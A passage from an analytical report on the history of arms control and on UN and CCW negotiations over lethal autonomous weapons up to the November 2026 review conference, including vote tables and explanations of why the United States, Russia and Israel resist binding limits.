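That contest had just become more expensive. *The Field Artillery Revolution and the European Military Balance, 1890-1914* (Stevenson, 2018) describes a new French field gun, the 75mm, whose barrel slid back into position after each shot so the crew didn't have to aim again. Early prototypes could fire up to 22 rounds a minute, whereas the older French gun typically fired one every five minutes. France held back the 75mm until Germany had committed to an inferior gun that would cost 140 million marks.

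*New Light on the Peace Conference* (Wairarapa Age, 1907), a newspaper account, traces the Russian proposal to the price of artillery. France and Germany had already paid for improved guns, but Russia and Austria-Hungary still had to pay for theirs. Russia's war minister, Kuropatkin, wrote a paper that the foreign minister took to the finance minister. Historians usually describe the paper as a plan for Russia and Austria-Hungary to forgo the new guns together.

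*Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (Hawkins, 1986) calls the Russian aim modest because a freeze would not have upset the balance of power. But the balance was about to shift against Russia, so preserving it would have benefited Russia considerably. Other governments had little reason to agree. The Spectator thought the Austrians would benefit most from a freeze, yet it reported that even their newspapers called the idea impractical.

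Russia dropped the plan at the conference. The historian Istyagin writes that after the war with Japan in 1904–05, the Russian government and the tsar opposed any limit on arms in principle. Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet, so a freeze would have preserved Russia's weakness. If that was the reason, Russia turned against limits when it had less to protect, as the threatened-incumbent hypothesis predicts.

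### Five years without bombing from balloons

The conference did agree to a five-year ban on bombing from balloons and similar new devices. Under the official text, which the ICRC publishes, the ban stopped applying to every side in a war if even one state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

Flight had advanced by the time the ban expired in September 1905. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify a renewal in 1907. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia either didn't sign or didn't ratify it.

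Britain's choice fits the threatened-incumbent hypothesis, because its navy could stop an invasion fleet but not an airship. France and Germany led the world in airships, so their refusal fits the capability hypothesis. The United States fits neither hypothesis very well, because the Wright brothers had made their first powered flights there and no likely enemy could reach it by air.

Most of the powers gave up bombing from the air while nobody could do it well, and wanted the option back once it looked useful. This suggests that new weapons are easiest to limit early, but that such limits may not last, because states may regret their promise once they learn what they gave up.

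### Britain's battleships and submarines

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than any earlier battleship and carried ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships had four. Older battleships lost much of their value, and Britain owned more of them than any other country.

Britain built the first all-big-gun battleship, *Dreadnought*, although the threatened-incumbent hypothesis implies that it should have tried to prevent such ships. The United States and Japan were already planning similar ships, so holding back would have saved little of the old fleet's value. British yards could also build faster than foreign ones, and *Dreadnought* took little more than a year. Britain traded its lead in old battleships for a lead in new ones, and still had more of the new ships than Germany when war came in 1914.

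Submarines threatened the same fleet, but Britain tried to abolish them. German submarines had sunk about 5,000 merchant ships in the First World War, and Britain needed imported food. It proposed abolition at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, and France led the resistance. France had long invested in submarines. In January 1899, just as Russia was proposing to ban them, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive said France was building six. At Washington, France had to accept a much smaller battle fleet than Britain's, and it saw submarines as the weaker navy's best defence. Britain tried again at the London conference in 1930, this time with American support, but France and Japan refused.

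Britain could build submarines, and had ended the war with more than a hundred. If the capability hypothesis concerns only the ability to build a weapon, it gets this case wrong. It works better if it concerns the expected gain, G. Britain expected to gain a lot from *Dreadnought*, but it expected little from submarines because its surface ships could already do most of what it wanted at sea.

The conferences instead produced rules on how submarines could be used. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to get the people on board to safety, but submarines have no room for them and are easy to attack on the surface. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the failure of such rules to these practical difficulties. States held back at first, but gave up their restraint under the pressure of war. CNAS thinks a complete ban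 might have lasted longer, though France would still have had to accept it.

### Mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

The 1997 landmine convention and the 2008 cluster munitions convention each have more than 100 members. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither. Mines can delay a large attacking army very cheaply, so incumbents have some reason to want them banned. But several also rely on them, as the United States long did in its plans to defend South Korea.

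CNAS counts both bans as largely successful, but it quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that produce or use the weapon stay out. The record is mixed by Crootof's standard. Britain, France and Germany destroyed their stocks, but Russia and Ukraine, which never joined the cluster munitions convention, have used these weapons against each other.

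In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine convention because of the threat from Russia. Russia had never joined the convention, so it could use mines without breaking it. That makes p equal to 1 in the decision rule, and a state with the values used above would compare 10 with 18. The five countries have long borders and, apart from Poland, small populations, so a shortage of soldiers may also have mattered.

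The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held, and the major powers have joined it, but they gave up very little by doing so. The ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. No state had built its forces around blinding lasers, and the lasers did not threaten any state's fleet or armour. The ban shows that states will renounce a weapon they find repugnant and hardly need, but it is weak evidence about whether they would limit a weapon that destroys tanks.

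### Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

Arming is expensive, so two rivals could often save money by agreeing to stop. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why they seldom do. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, so that fear can't be the whole explanation. But the inspectors would also learn other things, such as how to attack an air base they were checking for banned missiles.

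Their mathematical model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state complies if:

(s + d(1 − s)) × R ≥ s × W − k

Here s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the monitor detects a failed one. R is the reward for complying, which the state loses if the monitor catches it or if the new weapon becomes known. W is what the state gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying.

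Suppose, for illustration, that R is 20, W is 100 and k is 1. If s is 0.1, the right-hand side is 9, and the monitor needs at least a 39% chance of detection. If s rises to 0.15 and nothing else changes, the monitor needs at least a 65% chance. So a rival has to watch more closely when a state can build the weapon faster.

There is also a limit to how much a state can safely reveal, because a monitor that learns enough would do better to use the information in an attack than to keep the agreement. If a state could safely reveal only enough to give a 50% chance of detection, the two states could reach a deal in the first example but not in the second.

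Naval treaties between the world wars limited large warships without inspections, because spies and journalists could see the ships during the years they took to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors to tell civilian aircraft factories from military ones. Britain refused such inspections, partly because it feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material were, and that France would then stop believing its promise of help against Germany.

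The proposal to abolish submarines failed because France wanted them. Fear of cheating doesn't explain the failure, since the British Admiralty expected to hear quickly if anyone started building one.

Inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show how dangerous openness can seem to the state being inspected. The security office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, which American officials took as evidence that it was hiding something.

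Inspections that reveal little beyond compliance can make a limit easier to accept. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own soil. The 1987 treaty used narrower checks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, while revealing little else about the permitted missile.

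Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the naval race before 1914 less well. *Great Britain and naval arms control* finds that naval attachés could easily verify warship construction. Britain and Germany still failed to agree on limits, in part because Germany wanted a British promise of neutrality in return. Good monitoring makes an agreement possible, but both sides must also find its terms acceptable.

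Vaynman argues in a later book that leadership changes and other domestic upheavals sometimes allow rivals to reach agreements, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why some technologies are harder to monitor than others. They studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. For each, they asked how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A monitor needs more access when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

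| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits on numbers | Warships and combat aircraft: limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits on spread, with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and weapons in space: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". States have signed almost no agreements on the technologies there, and the main exception, the ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems. Treaties in easier categories can still expire, as New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, did in February 2026.

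A technology can also move between categories. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, the space rockets looked different, and the two sides agreed on limits.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better spy satellites. If satellites made the agreement possible, better monitoring tools might make agreements on AI software possible too. But if the missiles first had to look different, such tools may not be enough, because military and civilian software will probably remain similar.

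Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. This is an extrapolation, since their data set excludes technologies that form only part of a weapon. But it does include drones, and adding software that outsiders can't see is unlikely to make drones easier to monitor.

### Can anyone inspect software?

Even if inspectors could examine a drone's code to learn whether it chooses its own targets, the army could install different code the next day. CNAS notes that a state can change software far faster, and on a far larger scale, than it can build missiles or enrichment plants. Fujimoto and Benz add that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that any expert can check. Researchers do not yet have an equivalent way to show what an AI system will do.

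Examining the code would also reveal how the weapon recognises a tank, and so perhaps which decoys or paint would fool it. The decision rule can include this as D, the harm from the secrets that inspections expose:

L > G + pH + D

In the earlier example, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.2 brought the right-hand side down to 6.8. If inspections cut p by that much, the state will accept them only if D is below 3.2. For battleships, D was close to zero because nobody had to go aboard. For targeting software, D could be large, and p might stay high even with inspections.

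CNAS suggests basing limits on what outsiders can see. States could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry, as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. This would protect incumbents far better than a ban on autonomy, because piloted drones have done most of the damage. But small armed drones are hard to tell from civilian ones, and Ukraine could hardly give up the weapon it depends on most.

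States could also restrict the large computers that train AI models. This might slow the development of the most advanced systems, but it would do little to limit drones that run on cheap hobby computers, as some Russian ones do.

Vaynman and Volpe favour rules on behaviour over limits on what weapons states may own. An uncrewed ship that comes too close to a foreign warship breaks such a rule, whatever its code contains. But other states can respond only after the damage is done.

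### How the kind of limit changes who benefits

A state may oppose one kind of limit on a weapon and support another, because each helps different states.

| Kind of limit | Who gains most | Past example | If states applied it to military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | States that are ahead when it starts, or can't afford the next round | Russia's 1899 proposal | Would preserve the American and Chinese lead in models, and Ukraine's lead in drone experience |
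| Ban | Owners of forces that the weapon threatens, if they need it less than their rivals do | Britain's attempts to abolish the submarine | Would help incumbents only as far as autonomy, not remote control, causes their losses |
| Rule on use | States that can follow it at little cost | Rules on submarine attacks | Would cost least where trained people can approve attacks, and most where operators are scarce |
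| Curb on spread | States that already have the weapon | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Would favour states that make advanced chips and models |

A freeze can leave some states stronger than others. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States five tons of battleship each for every three allowed to Japan. This suited the two leading naval powers, which avoided an expensive race and stayed ahead. Japan accepted the ratio at first but came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

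Rules on how a weapon is used are the easiest limits to agree on because states don't have to destroy any weapons, but they are also the hardest to keep in wartime. They may suit established military powers with large staffs. If a rule required a person to approve each strike, the United States could have an officer do so from an air operations centre, but a Ukrainian unit under heavy jamming might have to either let the drone strike without approval or lose it.

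States that already have a weapon find limits on its spread more attractive than other limits, because they can keep their own arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty while enlarging their nuclear arsenals. Similarly, a government can resist a ban on autonomous weapons and still restrict exports of the chips that would help others build them.

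## How have states voted and negotiated on limits?

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They have also voted on the subject in the UN General Assembly every year since 2023, with more than 150 in favour each time. These votes create no legal duties. The CCW could produce a binding instrument, but a single party can block a decision, as Russia did in November 2026 over the word "negotiate".

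### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW in 1980. The convention sets general terms, and its protocols contain the rules for particular weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, counts five protocols so far, including the ban on blinding lasers. The most recent, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

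A protocol binds only the parties that separately accept it. If other parties adopted one on autonomous weapons, the United States or Russia could decline to accept it.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so they can adopt a text only if no party objects. One reluctant state can therefore stop the other 127 from using the convention to make a rule for themselves, even though it would be free to stay out of that rule. A state might want that power if it expected a widely accepted rule to put pressure on it later.

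The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and no state has a veto. Its resolutions on weapons are recommendations. All 193 members can vote on a draft twice, once in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and again about a month later in the full Assembly.

### Twelve years of expert talks

The CCW parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of diplomats and officials from any party that wants to attend, and it too works by consensus.

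In 2019, the expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Leading military powers could easily accept the principles because they mostly restated existing duties. The convention's 2021 review conference didn't agree to start negotiating a treaty.

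In 2023 the parties made the group's task more specific, asking it to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. Many states favoured a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

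The group finished on 5 September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was progress, because governments' definitions had been far apart. The text also contains the "set of elements" for a possible instrument.

Getting everyone to agree had a price. Løvold writes that American and Russian representatives deleted or weakened provisions that most states supported. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the director of Stop Killer Robots likewise accuses the two countries and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement. (Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. His reports are the most detailed public account of the talks, but not a neutral one.)

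### The votes in New York

The Assembly has asked for more over time. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views in a report, according to the UN summary reproduced in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In 2024 it set up informal talks in New York for 2025, open to states and non-governmental organisations, according to Klare (2024) in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", but didn't renew the New York talks. The 2026 draft called on the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

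The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) are official records of every state's plenary vote in those years. For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the states that voted against or abstained. The 2024 committee count comes from Human Rights Watch (2024). Each result gives the number of votes for, votes against and abstentions.

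| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey, Ukraine |
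| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Nine states, which Løvold does not name |

The names are from the plenary votes, except in 2026, where they are from the committee vote of 29 October.

Support has been roughly flat at a very high level, even though the Assembly moved from requesting a report to calling for negotiations. Votes in favour in committee fell by one, from 164 in 2023 to 163 in 2026. The 2023 plenary total was lower, at 152, but that vote took place on 22 December and 26 states didn't vote, so attendance probably explains much of the difference. Comparing the 2023 plenary vote with the 2026 committee vote would therefore give a misleading increase of 11.

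The opposition has changed more. The next table follows the states that matter most for comparing losses with votes.

| State | 2023 plenary | 2024 plenary | 2025 plenary | 2026 committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not against |
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not against |
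| India | No | Abstained | Yes or absent | Not against |
| Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Yes or absent | Not against |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | Not against |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Yes | Abstained | Yes or absent | Not against |

("Yes or absent" means that the state isn't on the UN's list of noes and abstentions. Sixteen members didn't vote in 2025. "Not against" also leaves open an abstention.)

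The most important change was in the American vote, which went from yes in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, to no a year later under President Trump. The resolution's wording is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Stop Killer Robots complained that the 2025 text was "a modest approach" that mainly supported the work already under way in Geneva. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also opposed two other resolutions on military AI that autumn. One of them, which only arranged informal exchanges of views, passed in plenary by 167 votes to 5. American policy on UN scrutiny of military AI had evidently changed as a whole.

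Israel moved from abstaining to voting no in the same year. Of the five opponents in 2026, all but North Korea belong to the CCW and could therefore block a decision there.

Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states voted yes in 2023 but abstained in 2024, when the Assembly set up talks outside the CCW. In 2025 the Assembly didn't renew those talks, and only Poland of the six still abstained. This pattern would fit an objection to a second forum better than an objection to limits themselves, but Poland is an exception, and some of the others may have been absent from that vote.

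India has moved the other way, from voting no to abstaining, and then to being listed among neither the no votes nor the abstentions. China and Turkey abstained in all three plenary votes.

### What a yes vote is worth

A government can vote for talks without scrapping a weapon, admitting an inspector or stopping a development programme. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution four months after announcing its Replicator drone programme. The vote was consistent with the programme because the Assembly had asked only for a report.

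Support also looks smaller when the question is more specific:

- 163 states voted in October 2026 for the CCW to move to negotiations.
- About 130 have said that they support a new treaty, according to a count that Løvold cites.
- 98 supported a binding instrument halfway through the November conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.
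- 42 said in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from the existing draft.
- 7 put their names to the main proposal for a negotiating mandate.

These numbers come from different bodies and dates, so the decline isn't a precise measure of falling enthusiasm. Some UN members don't belong to the CCW, and a state may support a proposal without sponsoring it. Still, the 163 votes don't show that 163 governments are willing to give up autonomous weapons. Many also have no realistic prospect of building an advanced one, so they would give up little.

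A vote against a resolution is better evidence of a state's position than an abstention. Only three to six states vote against, often including North Korea, and they can't prevent the resolution from passing. A government that accepts the embarrassment of joining them presumably cares about the outcome. An abstention could express mild opposition, a dispute over wording or a wish not to offend an ally.

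### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference was due to decide what would follow the expert group. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties spend 25 days in 2027 negotiating a protocol and have a draft ready that year. They wanted the negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September, and didn't specify any prohibitions themselves.

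On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower plan. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol due by the end. This was five more days than the seven states had proposed, but it also gave opponents an extra year.

The conference began in disarray on 16 November because Russia blocked the agenda. Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. He urged delegates by video to work towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it done in one year.

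Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening, all of the operative parts of the text were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. One proposal replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which was the expert group's old task, so states would have continued what they had already been doing for three years. Another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Delegates had also drafted a sentence under which the result would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

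The majority then gave up one term after another to win over Russia and the United States:

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would be presumed to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
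| Saturday, around 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the text shown at 2:00, and both were gone by 3:30. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

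It is less clear whether the United States would have refused too, because it didn't need to reveal this once Russia had refused. Løvold blames both countries in his headline and describes both as gradually weakening the text earlier in the week, but his account of the last hours mentions only Russian objections. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from several large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Delegates worked on the text in private, so outsiders depend on what participants chose to tell them.

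The parties will now try to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. They haven't agreed on whether it will be binding, whether it will contain prohibitions, or which weapons it will cover. A later meeting could still adopt it as a protocol, but any party could block it.

### Half full or half empty?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, because Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. Campaigners were more critical. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots criticizing the "watered-down mandate" and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, describing the result as "pushing the can down the road" for two more years.

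Nakamitsu has a point about where the talks are heading, since the old task was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to produce the instrument itself. The word "elaborate" need not rule out a binding treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later.

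But that committee's mandate specified a convention, and its members could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. The autonomous weapons mandate has neither feature. Losing the word "protocol" therefore probably matters more than losing "negotiate", and the consensus rule matters more than both. The campaigners' reading is the more accurate forecast unless Russia and the United States change their positions before 2028.

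Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. States negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions conventions that way after CCW talks disappointed them, but the largest military powers did not join either one.

### Softer agreements

Some governments that oppose a treaty have accepted voluntary commitments. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test military AI, train its users and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Each government judges its own compliance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports sixty endorsements and treats the declaration as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes accidents and misunderstandings between states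 less likely. Israel, Turkey and Ukraine endorsed it, but Russia, China and India did not.

Under the declaration, an incumbent agrees to manage its AI weapons carefully but doesn't have to give any of them up. The declaration also does nothing to protect the incumbent's ships and tanks from states that haven't endorsed it. Endorsement is therefore poor evidence for either the threatened-incumbent hypothesis or the capability hypothesis.

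The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, are also voluntary. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first one in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty states, including the United States and China, supported a general "call to action". Israel attended without endorsing it, and the organisers didn't invite Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about as many states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action".

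At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, both declined, even though the declaration was non-binding. As with the Assembly votes, the American position changed between 2024 and 2026.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrow understanding that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no inspections and no definition of control. It also required little of either country, since neither had announced any wish to let software launch its missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents it as a sign that even these rivals share an interest in avoiding an unintended war.

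Nuclear powers agreed much less on broader wording. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems that include AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China was not among the states that voted against it. The American vote doesn't strictly contradict the statement with Xi, because a command system includes much more than the launch decision. For example, software that sorts radar data for signs of an incoming missile would fall under the resolution but not obviously under the statement.

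## Why do the United States, Russia and Israel resist binding limits?

The United States, Russia and Israel all say they oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons mainly because existing law is enough. They may believe it, but each also expects these weapons to help its forces, and each has backed binding limits on other weapons when most of the burden fell on other states. The military benefit they expect explains their position better than the legal argument does, and much better than the damage drones have done to their tanks, ships and bases.

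### The American argument

International humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight, requires attackers to aim only at military targets, to cause no civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions to reduce civilian harm. The United States argues that these duties already require human judgment, and that commanders and operators stay responsible whatever the machine does. It also warns that a fixed standard of human control would hold back its forces against enemies who accept no such limit. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, finds these arguments in every American statement to the CCW's expert group.

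In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard such as "meaningful human control". The American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The American wording could permit attacks that a strict control standard might not. For example, a commander who sends a drone to spend an hour searching ten square kilometres for tanks to attack has used judgement in choosing the area and the time, but may have no control over which vehicle the drone hits.

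The United States also says autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it argued that software for identifying and tracking targets could make strikes more accurate and less likely to hit anyone else.

Under President Biden, American diplomats also called a treaty premature. In Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023), a State Department spokesman said negotiations were likely to fail because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. The department also feared that a treaty would restrict useful technology only in countries that obeyed it, and would not cover software outside the weapon, such as an intelligence program that mistakes civilians for terrorists.

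The complaint about definitions has been much weaker since September 2026, when the United States joined a consensus on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, it still opposed a binding agreement. According to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States proposed five more years of talks, aimed at a non-binding agreement. In 2023 it had at least invited treaty supporters to treat its own proposal as an intermediate step.

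### The Pentagon's own rule

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the mission, so a system that shoots down drones may need less human input than a munition circling over a city.

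A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some defensive systems, including operator-supervised ones that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. These exemptions make it easier for the Pentagon to use autonomy to protect legacy assets.

The rule may be about to loosen. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, so a newer version may already have replaced the 2023 one. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update, and asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders'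 ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026).

Congress, however, may impose a binding limit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law. The law would bind only the United States, which is the outcome American diplomats say they fear from a treaty. But the standard is worded flexibly enough that it would probably restrict the armed forces little.

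### What the United States would give up

American officials don't usually say they oppose a treaty in order to stay ahead, so this part of the explanation is inference. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the US refusal to sign that non-binding declaration to a fear that international rules would slow American deployment of military AI and erode the American lead. It adds that avoiding formal commitments lets Washington remain vague about what its autonomous weapons may do.

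A second American interest is offsetting China's advantage in numbers. China has more ships close to Taiwan and a far larger drone industry. When the Pentagon announced its Replicator drone programme in 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in mass. Autonomy would let a limited number of American operators use many more drones. The United States hasn't built those drones yet, so a treaty would restrict few existing weapons but take away a large expected gain.

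Autonomy can also protect the forces that drones threaten. Breaking Defense notes that the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot batteries already have automatic modes in which the computer identifies incoming threats and fires. To see why, suppose that radar detects 20 drones 5 kilometres from a base, flying at 50 metres a second:

5,000 / 50 = 100 seconds

An operator who had to approve every shot would have five seconds for each drone. In October 2026 Hegseth ordered the U.S. military to speed up its work on counter-drone defences (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

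This complicates the threatened-incumbent hypothesis. If a limit also covered the automatic guns and interceptors that defend ships and bases, it would make those ships and bases less safe. L, the decision rule's term for the legacy value that the limit preserves, could even be negative. Treaty supporters could avoid this by exempting defences against missiles and drones, though an American planner might still worry that later negotiations would narrow the exemption.

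The United States therefore fits the capability hypothesis well, but neither hypothesis explains why its position hardened in 2025. The American vote changed between December 2024 and autumn 2025, before Iran hit any American bases in the 2026 war, and American AI had not become much more useful in that time. The obvious change was in government. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Hegseth promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025. A Pentagon memo in January 2026 called for removing bureaucratic barriers to military AI. The Biden administration had also opposed a treaty, so the change of government explains the rejection of softer measures better than it explains the opposition to binding ones.

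### Russia's stated reasons

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) explains why Russia voted against that year's General Assembly resolution. Russia holds that humanitarian law fully applies to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized". It opposes "any artificial prohibitions" on developing or using them, and says suitable autonomous weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. It also wants the talks to stay in the CCW because the states developing the technology take part there. Russia can also block any decision in that forum, which the statement doesn't mention.

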